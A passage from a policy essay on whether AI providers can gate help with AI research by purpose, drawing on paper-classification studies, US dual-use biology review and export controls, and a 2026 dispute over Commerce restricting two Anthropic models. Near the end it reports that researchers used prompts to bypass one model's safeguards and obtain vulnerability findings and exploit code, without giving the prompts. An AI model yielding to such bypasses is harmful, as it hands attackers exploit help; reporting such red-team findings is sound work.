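Both models used the same written definitions. Silva and Oduro also compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller (2025). *Mind the Gap!* had classified many of the same papers under a broader definition of safety that included robustness and explanation. Of 1,882 papers that it labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Changing the definition therefore changed the classification of far more papers than changing the model did.

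People and models can also label papers differently when they follow the same instructions. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) compared one author's labels for 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology with those of two language models. Agreement (kappa) was above 0.7 on four of the six categories, but on "machine ethics and safety" it was only 0.53 with one model and 0.51 with the other. Some papers, such as those about attacks that make a model less safe, could reasonably go under either safety or robustness.

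Older results were even worse. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) asked non-expert crowdworkers to decide which works belonged in a database of research on the safety of transformative AI. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers scored 0.61 and GPT-3, a leading model of the time, scored 0.66. Today's models are much better at interpreting text, but the category is still ambiguous. The conference survey with the 954 papers used a 2026 model, and it still describes the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields as "inherently fuzzy". It also found that language models were poor at judging how relevant a paper was to existential risk, and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

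A provider can conclude from this that a written definition makes decisions more consistent, but not that the decisions are correct. Two models that apply the same bad definition will agree and turn away the same safety researchers.

### Eight tasks

The table below applies the four criteria to eight invented requests for help, each with enough background to try every criterion. "Technique" means what the method is mostly used for, and "effect" means the likely effect on safety relative to capability. "Unclear" marks cases where an informed judge could reasonably decide either way.

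| Task and who is doing it | Intention | Technique | Effect | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data, on a leading company's pretraining team | Safety | Capabilities | Safety | Capabilities |
| Training a reward model to make answers more honest, in a university alignment group | Safety | Unclear | Unclear | Safety |
| Fixing a distributed training job for a small model built to study deception, at a safety non-profit | Safety | Capabilities | Safety | Safety |
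| Building a benchmark of long agent tasks to warn governments, at an independent evaluator | Safety | Unclear | Unclear | Safety |
| Steering a model's internal activations to improve its mathematics, at a start-up | Capabilities | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Testing a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks, at a government safety institute | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Writing hard science questions for oversight experiments, in a general university department | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities | Unclear |
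| Designing a training method that needs less data, on a leading company's pretraining team | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |

The criteria agree completely on only two tasks, the jailbreak tests and the data-efficient training method. On four others, technique and intention give opposite classifications. Technique is the easiest criterion for a provider to see in a request, but a gate that relied on it would restrict three tasks undertaken for safety (the data filter, the non-profit's training job and the science questions) and would let the start-up steer its model towards better mathematics.

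Classifying research by institution works better in these examples, but only because most of the employers are known for either safety or capabilities, not both. It fails on the data filter, a safety measure that has to go through the team that trains the model. Classifying by effect gives the most sensible results when it gives any, but it doesn't settle how to classify reward models and agent benchmarks, two of the most common kinds of work on the list.

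Small changes to a project's background can also reverse the verdict. To make its reward model favour useful answers instead of honest ones, the university group might only have to change the instructions it gives the people comparing outputs. If the non-profit trained a model a thousand times larger, its repair would be the same, but the project could well add to the capabilities it was meant to study.

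### Naming a few activities instead

A provider could accept all of this and still write a workable rule by naming a few activities that are overwhelmingly capabilities work and leaving everything else alone. Lawyers and doctors use many categories that have borderline cases as well as clear ones, and few people would hesitate to classify the training method in the last row of the table.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains how a research-tracking service decides what to count as AI safety research. ETO says the field has no objective definition, then gives long lists of what it would ordinarily include and exclude. It ordinarily excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, such as a new variant of the standard training algorithm or a design that learns from less data. Anthropic takes a similar approach in limiting help with pretraining, training infrastructure and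 chip design, and biology has its own list-based definition of the research that needs special review.

A major advantage of a list is that reviewers can check requests against it. Two engineers who disagree about whether reward modelling is good for the world will probably agree on whether a script coordinates training across many machines. The provider can also leave reward models off the list, so it no longer has to settle the argument over human feedback.

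Even a short list is a rule about technique, so it still covers the data filter and the non-profit's training job. A threshold for the size of the training run would exempt the non-profit but not the data filter, which is part of a full-sized pretraining pipeline. The list also lets through a good deal of capabilities research. A gate from 2021 that covered only pretraining and chips would have missed training on human feedback, which was about to help turn language models into products for the general public. The provider would need to revise the list as the field changed, and each proposed addition would renew the disagreement about what the work is for.

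To find out whether the listed activities really are "overwhelmingly" capabilities work, a provider would have to study its own customers. Classifying papers cannot settle the question, because a paper's topic is a poor guide to the tasks its authors needed help with. An interpretability team, for example, may spend a month repairing training code. The provider could take a random sample of the requests its list catches, ask the users what they were working on, and verify some of the answers. The share of requests that came from safety researchers would give a rough measure of how much the list hinders their work.

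A provider that relies only on a list of restricted subjects is no longer gating by purpose, because a safety researcher who needs help with a listed subject gets the same answer as a rival company. Purpose affects the answer only if the provider makes exceptions, and then someone has to decide whose account of their work to believe.

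## Dual-use research review in the life sciences

For more than a decade, biologists in the United States have had to describe what they expect to happen in certain work on dangerous pathogens before their laboratory receives federal money for it. Colleagues at their institution check the description, and officials decide whether to fund the project. The reviewers are experts, know who the applicants are, and have weeks or months to decide. An AI provider would rarely have any of these advantages.

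### The definition of dual-use research of concern

The system grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Research Council report usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that it thought other scientists should discuss beforehand, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. It wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to do the first review, and it left decisions about publication mainly to scientists and journals. It also called for a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

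In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) proposed defining "dual use research of concern" as research that experts can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national assets such as equipment. Two qualifiers keep the definition from covering most of microbiology. "Directly" excludes results that an attacker would have to develop much further, and "reasonably anticipate" excludes remote possibilities.

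Dual-use reviewers judge research by its likely effects and hardly at all by the researchers' intentions. They assume the work is legitimate and ask what somebody else could do with the results. Because no reviewer has to decide whether an applicant really wants to prevent a pandemic, the system is a weaker precedent for gating AI assistance by purpose than it might appear.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

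The government turned the definition into rules in two steps. A March 2012 policy told federal agencies to review the research they funded, and a 2014 policy gave duties to the institutions where the research took place. Under both, a project had to meet three conditions to count as dual-use research of concern. It had to use one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and it had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. If it met these two conditions, reviewers applied a version of the 2007 definition to judge whether someone could directly misuse the results.

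A laboratory testing a new treatment for Ebola, for instance, would meet the first condition because Ebola was on the list. If the researchers expected none of the seven effects, the review would end there. If they expected the virus to become resistant to the drug, they would have to tell their institutional review entity, a committee required by the 2014 policy. The committee would assess the danger of misuse. If it found the project to be of concern, it would work with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency would have to approve that plan. Institutions could assign this role to their existing biosafety committees.

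The list and the judgement make up for each other's weaknesses. A laboratory knows which pathogens it holds, so there is little room to argue about whether the list applies. All 15 agents were also on a longer federal list of "select agents", whose holders already had to register with the government. But a pathogen's name is a poor guide to the danger of a particular experiment, and a list also catches people who do nothing unusual with the pathogen. For example, officials were reluctant to add the virus that causes COVID-19 to the select agent list because the reporting and inspection rules would have burdened the laboratories and clinics that were diagnosing and treating patients, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

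Judgement alone has the opposite problem, because every biologist would have to speculate about possible misuse, with no obvious point at which to start or stop. When regulators combined the two, only researchers whose work fell under the list had to make the judgement, and most of their projects were then cleared. But these policies did not cover dangerous experiments on unlisted pathogens.

An AI provider could likewise use a short list of restricted activities to decide which requests to judge more closely. Its list would be harder to apply, because a virus is either in the laboratory or not, while "pretraining" describes an activity, and a user can describe the same script in several ways.

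### The H5N1 dispute

The best-known test of expert review began before the 2012 policy. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted papers about modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. In December the NSABB advised withholding key details of both studies because it feared that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

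The groups then revised their papers and gave the board more data. The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. Journals published both papers that year.

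In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board said that the papers still raised dual-use concerns but that additional information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation". Kawaoka believed that the board had come to understand the work's value for public health better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He had an interest in seeing it that way, but at least some of the new information came from the people whose work was under review, and outsiders would have had trouble supplying it.

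The 12 to 6 vote also reflects little agreement. Two of the 18 voters picked at random would have been on the same side 53% of the time, compared with 50% if every member had tossed a coin. These were specialists who had the same manuscript and had met to discuss it. But the board agreed completely about the second paper, and disputes that reach a national board are harder than ordinary cases. The split shows how far experts can disagree about a hard case, but it is weak evidence of how often they disagree in general.

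The disagreement seems to be mostly about how people value the benefits. For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), auditors interviewed eight experts about research that gives pathogens dangerous new traits. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said it could pose safety and security risks. But they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, even though the H5N1 papers were by then more than a decade old. Arguments over what training on human feedback contributed to AI have proved just as hard to settle.

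The NSABB also reviewed the papers after the experiments were over, so in December 2011 it could advise only on who should read about the work. Later policies moved the main review to before the government funds the research.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories renewed concern about pathogen research. In one, staff mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. That October the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. People often call such work "gain-of-function" research, although the term strictly covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. NIH identified 21 projects with experiments subject to the pause.

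During the pause, the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, therefore set up a review for proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that are likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people, and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. The review excluded naturally occurring pathogens and some routine activities, such as surveillance and vaccine production.

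NIH or another funding agency first had to identify a relevant proposal and refer it to a departmental group, which applied eight criteria. These included whether the work was scientifically sound, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, and whether the researchers could work safely and respond to accidents. The group also had to find that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The funding agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

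Very few projects reached the departmental group. HHS had reviewed three by September 2022 and four by the time the framework ended. Three of the four had some experiments changed or removed so that HHS could fund them, and the fourth received no funding. For comparison, NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the dual-use list. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because they cover different pathogens and many projects run for several years.

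Two of the four projects had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause began. NIH redirected the money in those awards to other work, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* from ASPR, the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews. The departmental group approved both projects in 2018, so the restricted experiments had waited more than three years.

### An unclear threshold for referral

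The small caseload might mean that little research of this kind exists, or that agencies failed to refer it. In its 2023 audit, GAO could not rule out the second explanation. The departmental group saw only what funding agencies sent it. Agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had no standard for what that meant. One expert told the auditors that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain".

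HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that clearer criteria would help, while NIH called the existing ones well defined. Yet the NIH institute that handles most infectious disease research had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases. Every proposal that the departmental group reviewed up to September 2022 came from that institute, though this may only reflect where such research takes place.

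Two officials interpreting a phrase such as "reasonably anticipated" can apply different thresholds for years without either noticing. An AI provider at least knows its classifier's threshold, because that threshold is a number.

Outsiders couldn't check the departmental group's work either. HHS did not publish the members' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of proposals could expose intellectual property. GAO accepted these concerns but thought HHS could safely publish more. The 2026 audit found that agencies already reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews to the White House but not to the public. By December 2025, HHS had still not acted on the main recommendations from 2023.

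### From a list of agents to a judgement of risk

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens and covered many more agents than the original 15. Agencies had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, as that year was ending, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced and for federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" to stop in the meantime. NIH suspended projects in June. The White House had promised new rules within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any.

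The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. It keeps essentially the same seven effects as the 2012 policy but drops the list of agents, so research on any biological agent now falls under the policy if it could produce one of the effects and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

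The new policy has two main tiers. If the consequences could be serious, the government will not fund research that aims at one of the seven effects, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Research that only has the potential to lead to such an effect can be funded only after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead. The policy partly answers GAO's complaint about vague thresholds by defining "have the potential" to mean that relevant experts should expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy gives no figure to separate a non-trivial likelihood from a substantial risk, although one leads to a review and the other to a ban on funding.

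ASPR's public summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as a single clear standard. Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation expect the vague wording to complicate the rules. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said that in practice the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

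Purely computational work is largely exempt. Researchers may build models and use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation "of concern". The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology but that the policy does not ban it. Officials have thus kept the review at the laboratory, where they can inspect materials and withhold a grant.

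In late 2026 the system is between two sets of rules. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), said that projects NIH had flagged were to remain paused until it had its own requirements in place. The policy's deadlines were 18 October for setting up the independent body and 17 November for issuing guidance to institutions. Judging by press coverage since October, agencies had not issued the guidance by early December. ASPR's *Research Reviews* says that a federally funded research centre will run the independent body and that details will follow.

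### Delay and the cost to institutions

Huxiu reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics doubt that many of these belong in the highest risk category, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other paused projects concern antibodies and have no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous. If the critics are right, these are harmful false positives. By December 2026 the paused projects had been waiting for almost a year and a half, whereas a misjudged AI request can be sent to a weaker model within seconds.

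Once the new body is working, it should finish its reviews within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases. That is quick for a research grant, whose scientific review may take longer, but for someone debugging a training run, a wait that long would have the same effect as a refusal.

The main burden of review on institutions is staff time. A review entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the projects they assess. The institution must also appoint a contact person to certify funding applications, train its researchers every year and keep records of compliance. The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One passage requires one only where research has the potential for dangerous gain of function, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal money for life sciences.

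By a rough estimate, the committee meetings themselves take little reviewer time. If five reviewers spent two hours each on every one of NIH's 200 to 300 listed-agent projects, they would need 2,000 to 3,000 hours a year, or between one and two full-time jobs nationwide, not counting the researchers' own paperwork. The new policy adds much more work, because researchers must now assess every proposal for federal life sciences funding, including the great majority that pose no unusual danger, and state in writing whether the rules cover it.

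### Changing projects instead of stopping them

Supporters of review can argue that the number of refusals is the wrong measure, because review that rarely ends in refusal may still be working well. Researchers who expect questions about misuse, and have learned what a committee will accept, may choose a safer design before writing the proposal. A committee that objects to one experiment can also remove it and let the rest proceed.

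The four projects that reached the department offer some support, both because three of them changed and because of how the changes came about. In one case, the departmental group had found the proposal acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. When a proposal seems to need departmental review, NIH's infectious disease institute also lets researchers go through with the review, remove the experiments that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. The department's count doesn't include researchers who choose either of the last two options.

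There is less evidence that review changed scientific norms more widely. The rules made institutions set up committees and write plans for reducing risk, which must have led some researchers to think about misuse for the first time. But public records do not show how many proposals researchers redesigned or abandoned, or why. The US Food and Drug Administration told GAO that it had never turned down a pathogen project because of the project's risks. That could mean that researchers proposed only acceptable projects, the projects were never very risky, or the reviewers were lenient.

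Deterrence can also do harm. The chilling effect Gronvall describes and the improved norms supporters describe would both reduce the number of proposals, so that number doesn't show whether review deterred dangerous experiments or useful ones that researchers gave up out of caution. An AI provider would have the same difficulty if requests about pretraining fell after it introduced a gate, because the drop could come from capabilities researchers giving up or safety researchers no longer asking.

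### What an AI provider could borrow

Much of the system's strength comes from outside the review. The government can withhold money that laboratories need, and universities have reputations and other grants to protect. A named investigator proposes a project that will last for years and needs pathogen samples, secure laboratories and often made-to-order DNA. Sellers of that DNA may also screen their customers. But the system's reach depends on government funding. GAO found that federal oversight of privately funded research was limited, and according to the 2026 policy, extending the ban to all research would require further legislation.

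An AI provider controls access to its model, but many of its users work outside any institution and can take their requests elsewhere. It also has far more requests to review. A five-member committee that spent only ten minutes on each of the 10,282 flagged requests in the earlier example would need about 8,600 hours of its members' time.

Committees become more practical if they review projects instead of requests. If each of the fifty safety researchers in that example applied once for a project exemption, five reviewers could each spend two hours on every application, for a total of 500 hours. The reviewers could also propose changes to projects, as reviewers in biology do. A team that wanted help with a large training run might get an exemption for a smaller one, if it could answer its safety question equally well with the smaller model.

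The provider would still depend on what applicants said about their work. The new biology policy does more than the old ones to guard against false statements. Investigators and their institutions must vouch for each proposal, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project falls outside the rules. A researcher who makes one false statement a year therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited for it that year. The penalty is large enough to offset those odds, because the researcher can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years and the institution may also be held responsible. An AI user who lies on an application risks losing only an account. A provider could get closer to the deterrent in biology by asking employers to co-sign applications and suspending the whole organisation for a false one, but this would shut out independent researchers,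 who have no employer to sign for them.

An AI provider could notice a change in a project sooner than a funding agency could. NIH learns about a project mainly from progress reports, which may come only once a year, and the policy relies on researchers to stop and report within 24 hours if their work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research. A provider could check each request against the approved project as it came in, but a team that wanted to hide a change of direction could do that part of the work elsewhere.

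## Export licences for know-how and the nationality of users

Biology reviewers mostly judge what an experiment might produce, regardless of who carries it out. US export officials consider both the subject of the information and who will receive it, usually judging recipients by nationality. For decades, they applied export rules to laboratories and factories. In June 2026, the Commerce Department extended these rules to Anthropic's customers, and the company withdrew its two newest models from everyone.

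### When an explanation is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and know-how that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the statute behind the regulations defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This information can be a blueprint or an engineer's spoken advice. The regulations use the narrower word "required", which in most cases limits control to the information peculiarly responsible for a product's restricted performance. The process settings for etching an advanced chip may need a licence, whereas a lecture on how transistors work does not.

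Someone "releases" technology by explaining it, sharing documents or letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that a release to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who grew up in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas.

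Suppose a chip maker hires an engineer on such a visa. The company first finds its technology on the Commerce Control List, which gives the reasons for controlling each item. It then checks a chart to see whether those reasons apply to the engineer's country, and looks for an exception that would make a licence unnecessary. If it finds none, it applies to BIS for a licence, describing the technology, the job, the engineer's background and the measures that will keep the engineer away from other restricted work. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. Officials are supposed to resolve the application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. If they approve it, they usually attach conditions.

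Licence reviewers can consider whether an engineer might pass the knowledge to a foreign military. But whether they review the case at all normally depends on the subject matter and the engineer's nationality. Two engineers with the same job and equally good reasons for wanting the knowledge can face different rules because one is Canadian and the other Chinese.

### The exclusion for open science

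Most university research never goes through this procedure. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set a policy of leaving the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The government was supposed to classify any of that research it needed to keep secret.

The export regulations contain a matching exclusion for research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory can lose the exclusion by letting a sponsor veto publication. The exclusion applies only to what the research produces. Restricted chip designs that a company gives a university for a project remain controlled, even if the university intends to publish everything it learns from them.

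This test depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, which is a different kind of purpose from the one that matters to an AI provider. A gate that gave full help to everyone who promised to publish would admit most academic safety research. It would also admit published capabilities research, which any developer can use, and exclude safety work that companies keep private.

### Where purpose counts

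Officials do consider purpose under the end-use rules. An item that normally needs no licence can require one if the exporter knows it will contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to missiles, or to certain military activities. In January 2021 the first Trump administration added controls on exports for military-intelligence purposes in China and other countries of concern, according to Sen. Wyden's office.

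"Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, and an exporter can't escape the rule by ignoring warnings. Commerce lists red flags, such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. Without a red flag, exporters can generally rely on what customers tell them. The government therefore expects companies to act on signs of a bad purpose, but not to prove that each customer's purpose is innocent. An AI provider could do the same, but a capabilities researcher asking for help with pretraining code gives no such sign, because the request fits the researcher's job.

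Officials can also supply information that the exporter lacks. In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells a company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, so the company doesn't have to work out what the customer intends. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

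### Approvals and audits

Refusals have been rare. In a 2002 audit, GAO found that Commerce had approved 822 deemed-export applications in the 2001 fiscal year and rejected three. Most of the approvals were for people from countries of concern who would work with advanced computing, electronics or telecommunications. As with dual-use review, few refusals need not mean the system had little effect, because officials attached conditions to almost every licence and some employers may never have applied for candidates they expected Commerce to reject.

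GAO was more concerned about what happened outside the application process. Commerce had screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and picked out 160 cases for investigators, but it could not readily track the outcomes. It had not screened people already in the United States who were changing to a work visa. Its staff also did not regularly visit companies to check whether they were following their licence conditions.

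In 2004 the department's inspector general criticised the rule for considering only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, which meant that someone from a country of concern could come under looser rules by acquiring a second passport. The inspector general recommended considering country of birth as well. The regulations also defined "use" of equipment as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so teaching someone only to operate a machine generally did not release "use" technology. The inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or".

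Universities and companies objected that these changes would bring many ordinary laboratories under the licensing rules. Commerce withdrew the idea in 2006 and appointed an advisory committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the deemed-export rule no longer effectively served its purpose and should be replaced. It wanted officials to protect a much shorter list of technologies more strictly and to offer trusted organisations a simpler process. It also wanted them to consider a person's wider ties to other countries, including past residence and activities, because nationality is weak evidence of loyalty.

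The committee's two aims conflict. Checking someone's history would probably identify risky recipients better than checking a passport, but it would take longer and require more judgement. Commerce kept the simpler test of latest citizenship or permanent residency. An AI provider that replaced a list of restricted subjects with an inquiry into each user's purpose would be choosing the kind of check Commerce declined, which is slower and requires more judgement but would probably identify risky users better.

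Since 2011, employers who sponsor many kinds of skilled foreign workers have had to state on the visa petition whether the job requires an export licence. This is a modest demand, since they already have the worker's passport details and a description of the work when they file.

### A professor's students and a student's code

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project on using plasma devices to control drones in flight. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted technical data, and he took project documents on a trip to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him under the Arms Export Control Act, a separate law that the State Department administers for military items. A judge later sentenced him to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

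Prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that either student wanted to help a foreign military. The university's export control officer had warned Roth about the restrictions. Enforcement also depended heavily on people close to the research, since both Roth and the university knew where his students came from. A company whose customers sign up with an email address has no one who knows this about them.

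In the second case, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence because encryption software counted as a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and Bernstein challenged those too.

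In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning it let officials block speech before anyone had heard it. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate route to a court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and in 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on published encryption code. The case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling.

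Lawyers now face a similar question about whether an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. These protections bind the government but not private companies, so a company that declines to help with capabilities research can set up a gate more easily than officials can, and its users have fewer ways to challenge it.

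### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. BIS could apply the rule without knowing what users would ask a model, because training computation can be estimated from the hardware and time a developer uses, and the developer knows where it keeps the weights.

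The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and announced plans to rescind it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirements afterwards, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights are the part of an AI model that fits export law best, but that controlling them would hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers when people use a model over the internet. A strict control would instead affect the company's foreign researchers, including some of those it needs to fix safety problems.

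### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then used prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and the dispute that followed was about these cybersecurity safeguards, not the model's separate limits on help with AI development.

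At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered deemed exports and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for all customers that night.

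Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

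The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested the technique on other models and found that even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

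### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers. The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second was the "is informed" power for military-intelligence end uses. That rule concerns what particular users in particular countries will do with an item, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, based entirely on nationality rather than purpose. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

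It is also doubtful that a customer who uses a model remotely receives an export. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares a model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Handing source code to a foreign national in the United States can be a deemed export, but the rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The Commerce Department might reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers. The essay argues that this possibility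 should not make a chatbot's replies a controlled release, since the possibility of slow reconstruction does not make object code one.

Rozenshtein describes a theory more favourable to the government. Some of a model's answers might be "technology", if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item such as equipment for cyberattacks. Giving such an answer to a foreign user would then be an export. But this would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

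In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office on 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had for the order, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026; Mayer Brown).

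### The partial release and the return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a new letter. The exemption included "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the first recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, these customers could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone.

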